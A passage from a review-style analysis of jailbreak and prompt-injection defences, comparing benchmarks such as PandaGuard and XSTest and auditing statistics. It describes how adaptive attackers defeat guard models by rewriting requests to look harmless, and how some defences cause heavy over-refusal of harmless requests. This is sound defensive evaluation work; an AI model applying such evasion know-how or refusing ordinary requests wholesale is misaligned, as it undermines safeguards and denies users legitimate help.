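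Without the guard model, the other six safeguards together reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 74% to 57% on Vicuna and from 15% to 6% on Llama-2. The relative reduction was much larger on Llama-2, but refusal priming accounts for it, because priming alone had reduced that model's ASR to 5%.

### A different attacker

The guard model's strong results depended on the kind of attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the Vicuna test with a second adaptive attack, in which another language model reads the target's reply and rewrites the request. This attack tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the first attack. Its ASR against the undefended model was 22%, lower than the first attack's, but its ASR with the guard in place was 19%, compared with 3% for the first attack.

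Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to the wording of the prompts. The first attack surrounds the request with sentences that the guard recognises as a jailbreak attempt, while the second rewrites the request to look harmless. They argue that the guard is still of some use because 81% of the attempts against it failed. But 78% also failed with no guardrail, and the 95% interval for the success rate with the guard, 15% to 24%, includes the undefended rate of 22%. The guard may still have blocked many prompts that would have worked on undefended Vicuna, but the attacker made up for nearly all of them by rewriting.

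Refusal priming worked best against this attacker, with an ASR of 7%, although it had not protected Vicuna at all against the first search. An evaluator who ran only the first search would have kept the guard model and discarded priming, while the second search alone would have led to the opposite choice.

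## What benchmarks across many models show

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared two models closely, but two models are too few to tell which kinds of defence vary most. Larger benchmarks test up to 49 models, with less control over each comparison.

### Eleven defences on six small models

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested eleven defences on six small open models from 2024. They used the unsafe requests in XSTest, a public set of short prompts for checking whether a model refuses the right requests. These requests are plainly worded and contain no jailbreak, so the test measures how each defence changes a model's ordinary refusals. The table gives the percentage of unsafe requests that each model accepted with no defence and with each of seven of the defences.

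| Defence | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5-mini | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 11.1 | 7.5 | 28.0 | 31.5 | 15.0 |
| Self-Defend | 8.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Intention Analysis | 11.6 | 15.0 | 2.0 | 14.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| PriorityGoal | 7.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 10.6 | 7.5 | 18.6 |
| Retokenisation | 33.2 | 13.5 | 16.5 | 25.5 | 18.6 | 18.5 |
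| Self-Paraphrase | 24.1 | 21.0 | 31.5 | 31.2 | 30.2 | 19.1 |
| Llama Guard | 20.1 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 25.5 | 27.5 | 14.0 |
| Perplexity filter | 18.0 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 27.5 | 28.0 | 14.0 |

Self-Defend kept acceptance at 8.5% or lower on all six models. PriorityGoal was the best of the eleven defences on DeepSeek and the second worst on Llama. Retokenisation helped Phi considerably but nearly doubled acceptance on DeepSeek.

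Llama Guard, which checked the responses, and the perplexity filter made little difference on any model. The increases of about 2 points with Llama Guard on DeepSeek and Gemma must come from newly generated responses or inconsistent judging, because both guardrails can only block. Other differences of that size therefore mean little.

The paper gives the number of unsafe requests as 250, but the percentages don't fit that total. A rate of 7.50% is 15 out of 200, 18.09% is 36 out of 199, and 18.56% is 36 out of 194. The refusal rates for XSTest's harmless requests mostly fit 250, so the paper seems to have swapped the two totals. A few responses also seem to be missing from some runs.

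With about 200 requests per run, sampling error is too small to explain the reversals. PriorityGoal lowered acceptance on DeepSeek by 10.6 points, with a 95% interval of 4 to 17, and raised it on Llama by 18.1 points (11 to 25). Retokenisation lowered acceptance on Phi by 12.9 points (4 to 21) and raised it on DeepSeek by 15.1 (7 to 24). These intervals treat the runs as independent samples, but every run used the same requests, so comparing the runs request by request would probably give narrower intervals.

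A model-defence interaction is the difference between one defence's effects on two models. It is about 29 points for PriorityGoal between DeepSeek and Llama (19 to 38), and 28 for retokenisation between Phi and DeepSeek (16 to 40). These are the most striking results among 65 combinations of defence and model, so they are more likely to be due to chance, but both interactions remain distinguishable from zero after correcting for this.

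Different baselines can't explain these reversals, although they can make a defence help one model and harm another even when it stops attacks and induces new compliance at the same rates on both. Phi refused 68.5% of the requests without a defence and accepted only 7.5% with PriorityGoal, so PriorityGoal can have turned at most 11% of Phi's refusals into acceptances. If PriorityGoal had worked at the same rates on Llama, Llama would have accepted at most 10% of the requests, but it accepted 26%. The same calculation for retokenisation gives a maximum of 22% for DeepSeek, which accepted 33%. Each defence must therefore have changed the two models' behaviour in different ways.

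It is less clear that PriorityGoal made Llama more dangerous. The judge sorted responses into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal but did not rate how harmful they were, so an irrelevant or confused reply can count as an acceptance. PriorityGoal lengthens the average prompt to Llama from 67 to 811 tokens, and it cut Llama's accuracy on a set of school maths problems from 81% to 8%. Qwen's accuracy fell from 80% to 2%, but Mistral's only from 55% to 48%. Only these three models have maths results. Llama and Qwen, whose accuracy fell most, are also the two of the three that accepted more unsafe requests with PriorityGoal, so some of their extra acceptances may be useless replies.

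### The cost in refused harmless requests

Self-Defend gave Llama and Mistral nearly the same protection, but it made Mistral refuse far more harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on harmless XSTest requests that contain alarming words. Self-Defend raised the share refused outright from 4.8% to 17.2% for Llama and from 0.4% to 80.8% for Mistral. The other four models ended between 22% and 53%. On ordinary user queries, Llama refused 4.4% and Mistral 67.7%. Self-Defend kept unsafe acceptance on Mistral at 1% largely by making the model refuse most requests, including harmless ones, so safety results alone would make the defence look much more uniform across models than it is.

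PriorityGoal increased outright refusals of harmless XSTest requests on the three models where it lowered acceptance of unsafe requests, by 14 points on DeepSeek, 16 on Phi and 6 on Mistral. These refusals fell by about 2 points on Gemma and Qwen, where it gave no protection. Part of its benefit therefore seems to come from making some models more likely to refuse requests in general.

Retokenisation, which breaks up words, made DeepSeek and Llama accept more unsafe requests and refuse more harmless ones. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.8% to 18.3% on DeepSeek and from 4.8% to 25.3% on Llama. A general shift towards or away from refusing would have made one of these errors less common, so the broken-up words must have made it harder for the models to tell unsafe requests from harmless ones.

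The perplexity filter raised outright refusals of ordinary user queries by 41 or 42 points on all six models, as one would expect of a filter that checks only the prompt. But it lowered the acceptance of unsafe requests by at most 3.5 points, so its consistency had no practical value here.

### Nine defences on 49 models

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built PandaGuard, a framework for combining attacks, defences, models and judges, and used it to test nine defences on 49 models, ranging from open models with half a billion parameters to Claude and GPT-4o. They applied 19 attack methods to the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Llama-3.1-8B generated the attack prompts and served as the second model for defences that need one, so that differences between helper models would not affect the comparison. An attack counted as successful only if the judge gave the response the maximum score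 of 10, which is a much stricter standard than counting any failure to refuse.

The next table summarises Shen and colleagues' results for each model, averaged over all attacks. It covers the defences described earlier and Robust Prompt Optimisation (RPO), which adds a protective string found by automated search. Shen and colleagues call PriorityGoal "GoalPriority" and the version of Self-Exam they used "SelfDefense". The last column gives the smallest and largest relative reductions in attack success rate (ASR) among the 25 models with a baseline of at least 10%, because rounding in the published figures would distort reductions from lower baselines. The ranges are rounded to the nearest ten percent, and a minus sign means the ASR rose.

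| Defence | Average ASR | Highest ASR on any model | Relative reduction across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 39% | – |
| Paraphrase | 4% | 13% | 50% to 90% |
| Semantic Smoothing | 5% | 16% | 30% to 90% |
| Self-Exam | 5% | 13% | 40% to 80% |
| PriorityGoal | 6% | 23% | −20% to 100% |
| Self-Reminder | 6% | 24% | 0% to 90% |
| SmoothLLM | 9% | 25% | −70% to 50% |
| In-Context Defence | 10% | 29% | −70% to 50% |
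| RPO | 11% | 35% | −60% to 40% |
| Perplexity filter | 12% | 37% | −20% to 40% |

The averages for PriorityGoal and Self-Exam are one point apart, but PriorityGoal's effect varies much more between models. PriorityGoal cut the ASR on Llama-3.1-405B from 10% to 0% but raised it on Qwen2.5-3B from 14% to 17%. Self-Exam removed at least 40% of successful attacks on all 25 models, which is a good reason to prefer it for a model that the benchmark doesn't cover.

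Some of the variation is error. On one version of DeepSeek-V3, the ASR was 9% without a defence and 20% with the perplexity filter. A filter that only blocks can't raise the ASR, so the two runs must have differed in some other way. The text and figures are also inconsistent in places. For example, the ASR for undefended DeepSeek-R1 is above 20% in the text but 17.7% in the figure.

The increase in ASR on Gemini-2.0-Flash with SmoothLLM, from 11% to 19%, is harder to dismiss. ASR also rose by 5 points on each of the other two Gemini models with SmoothLLM, and by 4 to 7 points on all three with RPO. One faulty run wouldn't produce the same pattern on three related models. On Llama-3.3-70B, however, SmoothLLM halved the ASR from 16% to 8%.

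### Whether small open models gain more

Shen and colleagues conclude that smaller open models benefit more from external defences than larger proprietary ones. Their figures support this for absolute reduction. Averaged over the nine defences, the attack success rate fell by 15.6 points on Qwen3-1.7B, from 38.8% to 23.2%, and by 2.4 points on Claude-3.7-Sonnet, from 3.8% to 1.4%. But the relative reduction was larger on the Claude model, at 63% compared with 40% on the Qwen model.

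The same is true of larger groups of models. For the 15 open models with up to about 8 billion parameters, the nine defences together cut the average ASR from about 16% to 10%, a drop of 6 percentage points and a relative reduction of 38%. For the seven Claude and OpenAI models, they cut it from about 3.1% to 1.7%, a drop of 1.4 points and a relative reduction of 46%. For the three Gemini models, which are also proprietary, the relative reduction was only about 14%. The relative reduction therefore differs more between these two proprietary groups than between the Claude and OpenAI models and the small open ones.

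On average, the nine defences lowered the attack success rate on Gemini-2.0-Flash only from 10.7% to 10.1%, partly because increases from some defences offset decreases from others. Paraphrase and PriorityGoal each brought it down to 3%, but SmoothLLM, In-Context Defence and RPO raised it to 18% or 19%.

Defences that consist of written instructions usually cut the ASR by a larger proportion on larger models. In Llama 3.1, PriorityGoal cut it from 14% to 11% on the 8-billion-parameter model, from 13% to 2% on the 70-billion model, and from 10% to 0% on the 405-billion model. Self-Reminder cut it to 6%, 3% and 1% on the same three models. In Qwen3, PriorityGoal stopped 35% to 41% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on the two smallest models, and 70% to 84% on the models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Small models may be unable to follow a long safety instruction reliably.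 If so, the six small models that Zhang and colleagues used are a hard test for PriorityGoal, and its failures there may be weak evidence of how it performs on large models.

Both benchmarks also tested PriorityGoal on Llama-3.1-8B. It raised unsafe acceptance by 18 points in Zhang and colleagues' test but slightly lowered ASR in PandaGuard. The prompts and judges differ, so PandaGuard's result doesn't refute the rise. The two results would be compatible if the extra acceptances were mostly useless replies, because a judge that counts only fully harmful answers would exclude them. Neither benchmark shows much benefit from PriorityGoal on this model.

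### Two verdicts on paraphrasing

Paraphrasing is the strongest defence in PandaGuard. But Zhang and colleagues tested Self-Paraphrase, in which the target model paraphrases each request itself, and found that it increased unsafe acceptance on five of the six models. The increases on Llama (24 points) and Gemma (10 points) are larger than sampling error would explain.

One difference is that the XSTest requests contain no jailbreak, so paraphrasing has no trick to destroy, as it can when a jailbreak depends on exact wording. Shen and colleagues' results by type of attack support this explanation. Averaged across models, paraphrasing cut the ASR of an attack that finds its prompts by random search from 35% to 5%, and that of a role-play template from 23% to 4%. It cut the ASR of an attack that only rewords the request from 20% to 15%. Self-Exam, which checks the response and so depends less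 on the wording of the request, cut the ASR of the same rewording attack from 20% to 6%.

The other difference is which model does the paraphrasing. PandaGuard used Llama-3.1-8B for every target, so all 49 models received rewordings from the same source. With Self-Paraphrase, both the rewording and the response vary between models. A similar difference may explain why Self-Exam did so much better in PandaGuard than in Zhang and colleagues' test, where each target examined its own answers and acceptance never fell by more than 6 points. Neither benchmark compared a shared helper with self-checking on the same prompts, so how much this matters is still unknown.

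### Evidence for similar protection across models

In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025) report that one set of defences reduced successful attacks by similar proportions on seven models. They tested systems that look up documents and add them to the prompt, using 847 cases in which a document contained malicious instructions. The first of the three defences filters retrieved text by comparing it with known benign and malicious passages. The second marks the boundaries of each document and tells the model not to follow instructions in it, and the third uses a separate classifier to check the response.

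Across all seven models, the three layers together cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 73.2% to 8.7%, a relative reduction of 88%. Without defences, the ASR ranged from 61.4% on Claude 2.1 to 82.3% on Mistral-7B. If the relative reduction were the same for every model, those two would end at about 7% and 10%, although Mistral's rate would have fallen by 18 points more. Ramakrishnan and Balaji show the defended rate for each model only in a chart, without uncertainty estimates, so it is hard to check how similar the reductions were.

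Even if the finding is correct, it is consistent with the variation found elsewhere. The first and third layers don't rely on the target model to resist an attack. The second does, but the paper gives no per-model results for it alone, so the other two layers could have hidden any differences it produced. All seven models date from 2023 and were highly vulnerable, so differences in their baselines could have had little effect on the reductions. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and the response check in particular might be less effective against an attacker who knew about it.

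Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026), in *AlcaTRAz*, also argue that one defence can work across many models. AlcaTRAz inserts punctuation at chosen points in the prompt to disrupt a jailbreak while leaving its words readable. A search over many candidate rules found a single rule, which they then applied without changes to 33 open models under 22 types of attack. They compared it with Llama Guard, PriorityGoal and RA-LLM, a defence that deletes random parts of the prompt. A judge rated every response from 0 to 10 for how fully it answered the request, and each defence received a combined score:

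combined score = fall in the rating on harmful requests + change in the rating on harmless requests

AlcaTRAz had the highest combined score in 73.4% of the pairings of model and attack, and won most of the pairings on 27 of the 33 models. This is good evidence that its advantage over the other three doesn't depend on a few models, but a ranking can't show whether the models gained equally. AlcaTRAz wins a pairing whether it leads by a tenth of a point or by five, and even if the model remains easy to attack. Averaged over all models, the rating on harmful requests fell from 6.65 to 4.48 with AlcaTRAz, and 26.9% of the responses still scored 8 or higher.

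AlcaTRAz's competition was also weaker than it looks. Llama Guard reduced the rating on harmful requests much further than AlcaTRAz did, to 1.30, but it also cut the rating on harmless questions from 8.62 to 1.10, which ruined its combined score. It was probably set up badly, and Reš and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds and implementation may be responsible. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Llama Guard barely changed how often Gemma, Mistral or Qwen refused harmless XSTest requests. If it had affected harmless questions as little in Reš and colleagues' test, it would have easily beaten AlcaTRAz on average.

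RA-LLM and PriorityGoal each lowered the average rating on harmful requests but raised the share of responses that scored 8 or higher, from 49.8% to 52.7% and 54.8% respectively. An average can therefore improve while the most harmful answers become more common. The search for AlcaTRAz's rule used the same judge that rated the final results, so the rule may be fitted to that judge. Reš and colleagues do not claim that the rule protects against attackers who know it.

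### Which kinds of defence vary most

The defences that protect some models but make others more vulnerable are mostly ones that alter the prompt and rely on the target model to respond safely, such as PriorityGoal, retokenisation, SmoothLLM and In-Context Defence. For In-Context Defence, the variation is partly predictable. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) describes choosing the best example of a refused attack for each of several models, then adding it to prompts for other models. Across 51 target models, the defence worked less well the more a target's behaviour differed from that of the model the example was chosen for. The rank correlation between this difference and the defence's effect was −0.88 with one judge and −0.82 with another, where −1 would mean that the effect always fell as the difference grew.

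Those correlations come from ten group averages, which hide most of the variation between individual models. Choosing an example from a behaviourally similar model improved the results by only 3.8% or 1.4% over a random choice, depending on the judge. It also worked better than choosing an example from another model by the same provider, so a shared provider is not a reliable sign that a defence will carry over.

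Defences that give every target model the same outside help are more consistent. Paraphrase and Self-Exam, both with Llama-3.1-8B as the helper, left no model in PandaGuard with an ASR above 13%. They still let through about three times as many attacks on the worst models as on average, and PandaGuard did not test attackers who adapt to them. Self-Defend also protected all the models Zhang and colleagues tested, but the extra refusals of harmless requests it caused varied more between models than its protection did.

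Guard models should be among the consistent defences, because they don't rely on the target model to refuse. These benchmarks test that poorly, because Llama Guard hardly changed anything in one and blocked almost everything in another. A stronger classifier may do better. Xin and colleagues generally got the lowest pass rates with OpenAI's reasoning model o3, whichever kind of jailbreak they tried. The perplexity filter was among the most consistent defences in both Zhang and colleagues' test and PandaGuard, but it was also among the least useful, so a small spread between models is worth having only if the defence stops a large share of attacks.

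## When a defence raises the attack success rate, and when the rise is chance

When attacks succeed more often in a test with a defence than without it, the defence may have made the model more willing to comply. The rise could also occur because the model sampled different answers in the two runs, or because the judge scored them differently. The rises that Zhang and colleagues found with PriorityGoal and retokenisation were too large to be explained by sampling error. Other published rises come from smaller tests, and in several cases the defence can't have caused them.

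### Six models and a hundred circulating jailbreaks

Pratap and colleagues ran six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters on a workstation, using the default settings of Ollama, a program for running models locally. Their 100 prompts are fluent requests that use role play, personas or hypothetical scenarios, so a defence has no gibberish to detect or break up.

Before looking at the results, Pratap and colleagues wrote down the assumption behind each defence and the pattern they expected if the attacks violated it. SmoothLLM assumes that an attack depends on a fragile string of characters. This holds for optimised suffixes, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that SmoothLLM cut their attack success rate (ASR) to below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. A role-play scenario keeps its meaning when a few characters change, so Pratap and colleagues predicted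 that SmoothLLM would leave the ASR at or above its baseline. They made the same prediction for Semantic Smoothing, which preserves meaning by design. They expected Self-Denoised Smoothing to rebuild the attack, because a model that fills the gaps in a role-play prompt will tend to restore the role play.

The table gives the ASR for each model, in percent.

| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma 4 | OLMo 3.1 | Qwen 3.6 |
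|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 56 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothLLM | 38 | 49 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 36 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Semantic Smoothing | 32 | 62.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Erase-and-Check | 20 | 43 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Perplexity filter | 11 | 52 | 1.2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Eleven of the 30 attack success rates measured with a defence are above the model's baseline, and Pratap and colleagues conclude that defences sometimes make models less safe. The count makes the problem look bigger than it is, because seven of the eleven rises are on the four models that start at 0%, where a rate can only stay the same or rise. On Phi-4 and Granite, where the rates could move either way, four rose and six fell.

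Fixing the predictions in advance is good practice, but they were mostly predictions that the defences would not help. "At or above baseline" covers anything from no change to a large rise, and the researchers did not predict that any particular model would get worse. They expected SmoothLLM's vote to reproduce the model's undefended behaviour, which would have kept Phi-4 near 24%. After it rose to 38%, they hypothesised that random character changes disturb the surface patterns that trigger refusals, which would matter most for a model already close to complying. If so, more character changes should raise Phi-4's attack success rate further, but they tested only one level.

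### What a majority vote does to borderline prompts

The vote itself could also raise or lower the ASR. Suppose a defence makes 11 copies of a prompt, and the model complies with each copy independently with probability p. The user gets a harmful answer if at least six copies do:

Pr(harmful answer) = Σ C(11, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 6 to 11

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of 11. If p is 30%, the chance of a harmful answer falls to about 8%. If p is 60%, it rises to about 75%. For each prompt, the vote makes the model's more likely response even more likely.

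Two models with the same baseline can therefore respond to the vote in opposite ways. For example, one model might comply 60% of the time with each of 40 prompts out of 100, and another 30% of the time with each of 80, with both always refusing the rest. Both have an expected ASR of 24%, but the vote raises the first model's ASR to 30% and lowers the second's to 6%.

Pratap and colleagues did not report how often each model complied with each prompt, so this explanation rests on arithmetic rather than on their findings. It can't fully account for Phi-4's increase. With 11 copies, the vote multiplies the chance of a harmful answer by at most about 1.32, which would raise a 24% baseline to no more than about 32%. A true rate of 38% would mean that the character changes also made Phi-4 more likely to comply, or that the measured baseline was too low.

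The effect of a vote depends on how many prompts are borderline, which varies with the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, estimated the success probability of each of 100 harmful prompts from repeated responses. As the temperature rose, the average probability barely changed except at the highest settings, but the probabilities of individual prompts became much more varied. A vote may therefore have very little effect at a low temperature and a considerable effect at a higher one, even if the model's ASR is the same at both.

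### A filter that never fired

The perplexity filter's results are an unintended check on how much of the table is noise. Pratap and colleagues report that the filter detected none of the attacks at any of five thresholds. Yet with the filter, Phi-4's ASR fell from 24% to 11%, and Gemma's rose from 0% to 5%. A filter that only blocks cannot raise the ASR on a fixed set of responses, so Gemma's rise must have another cause.

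The row combines five passes over the same 100 prompts, one for each threshold. Rates of 5%, 1.2%, 11% and 52% correspond to 25, 6, 55 and 260 successes out of 500. These add up to 346, the total the researchers report. DeepSeek's six successes can't be split evenly across five passes, so some responses or verdicts must have changed between passes.

If the filter never acted, all five passes were further runs of the undefended models. The 13-point drop on Phi-4 would then be a difference between two sets of undefended runs, and it is almost as large as the 14-point rise with SmoothLLM. Pratap and colleagues call that rise statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.03. The same test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the drop with the filter, even if its 500 results count as only 100.

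The researchers also describe 803 of the 3,000 records as "filtered" by a token-ratio rule, but they don't explain what happened to those prompts. If the system blocked them, part of the drop on Phi-4 could be real protection, though blocking still wouldn't explain the rise on Gemma.

Erase-and-Check also only blocks prompts, but it accounts for three more of the eleven rises, including DeepSeek's from 0% to 11%. The researchers may also have miscalculated its ASR, judging by the published account. Erase-and-Check is supposed to block a prompt if its filter flags any version of it. In 283 of its 1,800 records, every shortened version was unsafe, yet 91 of these records count as successful jailbreaks. If "unsafe" means that the filter flagged the version, the reported ASR includes attacks that the defence would have blocked, and removing them would lower the average from about 13% to 8%.

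### How far a rate can move by chance

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how much a model's responses vary between runs by sending 876 plainly worded harmful requests to four small open models. Each model received each request 20 times, across four temperatures and five random seeds. A judge sorted each response into refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests changed category at least once. At the highest temperature, 13% to 24% changed category when only the seed varied.

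Some requests changed category even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next word. Larsen attributes this to small differences in how the hardware does the arithmetic, and to the judge. For one model, the judge alone caused at least 9 of 81 such changes.

Most of these changes cancel out in the total, though. If 20 of 100 prompts each had a 50% chance of success and the rest never changed, two runs would usually differ by no more than 6 successes. A model with an attack success rate of 24% varies most when every prompt has the same 24% chance of success. Even then, two runs would differ by more than 12 successes only about one time in 20.

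Random sampling of responses is therefore unlikely to explain either of the large changes on Phi-4, or DeepSeek's rise from 0 to 11 successes with Erase-and-Check. If the two DeepSeek runs had been equivalent, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times. The runs probably differed in some other way, perhaps in a setting, a software version or how the judge received the responses. SmoothLLM may well have raised Phi-4's ASR, but the rates also changed with a filter that never fired, and whatever caused that change could have raised Phi-4's ASR too.

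The test that Pratap and colleagues used also doesn't account for both runs using the same prompts. A paired test uses only the prompts whose outcome changed between runs. If exactly 14 changed on Phi-4, all from a failed attack to a successful one, the p-value would be about 0.0001. If the 24 successes without SmoothLLM and the 38 with it were all on different prompts, 62 would have changed and the p-value would be about 0.08. The published totals are consistent with both cases. Even the smaller p-value would show only that the two runs differed, and attributing the difference to SmoothLLM would still require repeating the undefended run.

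The rise isn't implausible, given the increases that Shen and colleagues found with SmoothLLM on three Gemini models.

### Changes that are harder to dismiss

Granite's fall from 56% to 28% with Self-Denoised Smoothing is much stronger evidence of a real effect than any of the rises. The fall is twice as large as the filter's drop on Phi-4, and it remains significant after a correction for 30 comparisons. The main uncertainty is that 43 of the 600 runs with this defence ended in errors, and Pratap and colleagues don't report how many were on each model. If the errors were spread evenly across the models, Granite's rate would still be only about 33% even if every run that ended in an error would have been a successful attack, but the result would be much less certain if most of the errors were on Granite.

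The attack success rate was higher with Semantic Smoothing by 8 points on Phi-4 and 6.5 points on Granite, but both rises are within sampling error. The Semantic Smoothing test also used 200 conversations per model, compared with 100 for the baseline, so part of each difference could come from a different mix of prompts.

The evidence for a gap between models is stronger than the evidence for any difference between defences. Phi-4 and Granite had a higher ASR than the other four models in every single-turn test, whichever defence was in place. Pratap and colleagues conclude that, at least against this kind of attack, a model that refuses reliably without a defence is a better choice than a weakly trained model with one of these defences.

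That advice doesn't extend to attacks that split a harmful goal over several turns. In a separate test with a sequential monitor in place, these attacks succeeded 76% of the time on DeepSeek, which had refused every single-turn prompt, and 5% of the time on OLMo. The average over the six models was 42%, about 29 points above the single-turn baseline. The researchers ran no multi-turn test without the monitor, so this difference doesn't show that the monitor made the models less safe, and they warn against comparing the two rates.

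The monitor raised an alarm in 306 of the 2,526 successful attacks. Even if it had halted each of those conversations in time, the attack success rate would have fallen only from 42% to 37%.

### The uncertainty of an interaction

In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman tested four defences on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 20 prompts per model. Half the prompts used role play, and half disguised the request with ciphers, odd spellings or similar means. The paraphrasing defence raised the number of successful attacks from 10 to 12 on Mistral and lowered it from 9 to 1 on Llama. The attack success rate therefore rose by 10 percentage points on Mistral and fell by 40 on Llama, a model-defence interaction of 50 points.

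An interaction is less certain than either effect by itself, because it combines the errors of four measured rates. If p is a measured rate and n the number of prompts behind it, the sampling variance of that rate is about p(1 − p)/n. When the four samples are independent, their variances add up:

standard error = √[(0.50 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 20] ≈ 0.20

The interaction is about 50 points with a standard error of 20, and its 95% interval runs from 11 to 89. The interval is rough because one of the rates is based on a single success, and because the four runs shared prompts and so were not independent.

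At face value, this is reasonable evidence that paraphrasing affected the two models differently, but almost all of that evidence comes from the fall on Llama. The 95% interval for Mistral alone runs from a 21-point decrease to a 41-point increase. Niloy and Rahaman also say that two extra successes are too few to support a strong claim.

Pratap and colleagues used 100 prompts per model, so they could estimate more precisely how much a defence's effect differs between models. The effect of Self-Denoised Smoothing differs by 40 points between Phi-4 and Granite, with a standard error of 9. The effect of SmoothLLM differs by 21 points, with a standard error of about 10. The interval for SmoothLLM only just excludes zero, and it does not allow for unexplained differences between runs.

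Niloy and Rahaman suggest that paraphrasing may remove wording that a model's refusals depend on. Their main experiment points to another explanation for why paraphrasing helped only Llama. Each model paraphrased its own prompts, which may have turned some disguised requests into plain ones. Llama-3.1 gave no harmful answers to plain requests, but Mistral gave harmful or partly harmful answers to 46% of them. Removing the disguise would then stop an attack on Llama but make little difference on Mistral.

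### How a judge can create or hide a difference

Niloy and Rahaman scored the defence test with a rule that counts a response as a successful attack unless it contains a listed refusal phrase or is very short. The listed phrases use only straight apostrophes, so the rule misses a refusal such as "I can't" when the model writes it with a curly one. In their larger test, at least 49 of about 102 successes on Llama-3.1 were refusals of this kind. They found none on Mistral. The rule also counts as successes many replies in which the model failed to decode a disguised request.

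The effect of such errors is easier to see in a formula. Let t be the true ASR, s the share of harmful responses that the judge counts as harmful, and e the share of harmless responses that it wrongly counts as harmful. Then

measured ASR = t·s + (1 − t)·e

If s and e are the same with and without the defence, then

measured change = (s − e) × true change

As long as s is larger than e, the judge's errors shrink the measured effect of a defence but can't turn a fall in the ASR into a rise, except through sampling error. They can still make a defence appear to work better on one model than another when it doesn't, because s and e may differ between models. Suppose a defence truly cuts the ASR by 20 points on two models. If s − e is 1 for one model and 0.5 for the other, the measured reductions will be 20 and 10 points.

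The rule's errors can also change when the defence is added. A paraphrased prompt may lead Llama to phrase its refusals differently, so that the rule matches refusals it had missed. Some of the fall from 9 successes to 1 might then be a change in wording or punctuation. If four of the nine were really refusals and the other counts were correct, the true change on Llama would be from 5 to 1. The interaction would drop to 30 points with a standard error of 19, so its 95% interval would include zero.

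Niloy and Rahaman also had a language model judge the responses in their larger test. Under rule-based scoring, the attack success rates were 17% for Llama-3 and 41% for Llama-3.1, but with the language model judge they were 17% and 18%. Niloy and Rahaman did not rescore the defence test this way, and they had not yet validated the language model judge against human labels. In a preliminary check, a non-expert found far fewer harmful responses than the language model had.

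Larger samples would not correct for a judge that is systematically wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that significance tests and confidence intervals account only for sampling variation, so such a judge can give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. A thousand prompts scored with the same faulty apostrophe rule would give a narrow interval around a misleading difference.

A judge may make more mistakes because a defence works. F41LUR3-F1R57, a group that runs an AI safety project called Failure-First, tested three sets of safety instructions on three models and scored 120 responses with a keyword judge. The ASR was 50% without a defence and 40% with a five-rule safety instruction. When a language model judged the same responses, the rates were 33% and 3%. With the instruction in place, models often discussed a request at length before declining it, and the keyword judge counted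 the discussion as compliance. If the language-model judge was right and the keyword judge caught every harmful answer, the keyword judge wrongly flagged 25% of harmless responses without the instruction and 38% with it.

One of the other instructions had seemed to increase the success rate of emotionally manipulative prompts by 33 points, but when the language model rescored the results, it counted none of these attacks as successful, with or without the instruction.

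### Six prompts per model

A later test by F41LUR3-F1R57 was too small to be conclusive. The group gave two models the same five-rule instruction and attacked each with six prompts that try to replace the model's identity. The number of successful attacks stayed at 3 out of 6 on Nemotron-3-Super and fell from 5 to 2 on Qwen 3.5. The group suggested that Nemotron prioritises later instructions and Qwen earlier ones, but noted that it had only inferred this from their behaviour.

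The defence's effects on the two models again differ by 50 points, as in the paraphrasing test, but with six prompts per run the standard error of that difference is about 38 points. Most of the difference disappeared when F41LUR3-F1R57 rescored the test with a different judge. Under the new scoring, the defence reduced successes from 5 to 3 on Nemotron and from 6 to 3 on Qwen, so the two effects differed by one prompt. The group called its earlier finding of no effect on Nemotron an artefact of the keyword judge.

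After the second scoring, successful attacks on a third model, GLM-5, still appeared to rise, from 4 to 6. With so few prompts, a difference at least that large would occur by chance almost half the time. The group called for at least 20 prompts per run.

An early pilot report by F41LUR3-F1R57 described a defence that raised the attack success rate (ASR) on a small Nemotron model from 20% to 30%, which with ten prompts is one extra success. In *New Models, Same Vulnerabilities*, the group retracts its claim that some defences raise the ASR by about 10 points, because it found no difference after rescoring with more responses. It says the instruction's benefit on Qwen 3.5 held up, with a 40-point reduction in ASR (p = 0.004).

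## The same injection filter in front of different agents

A prompt injection succeeds if an agent obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu et al., 2025) distinguishes this from jailbreaking, which aims to get past a model's safety training. The hidden instruction may be ordinary, such as making a payment or forwarding a file, so a model that refuses every harmful request may still obey it.

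### Measuring obedience instead of harm

Injection tests can often check for a specific result, whereas a judge of harmful answers has to decide how bad a text is. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office agents, a program checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. SEP, a benchmark of short tasks, gives each injected instruction a known answer and counts the attack as successful if that answer appears in the response.

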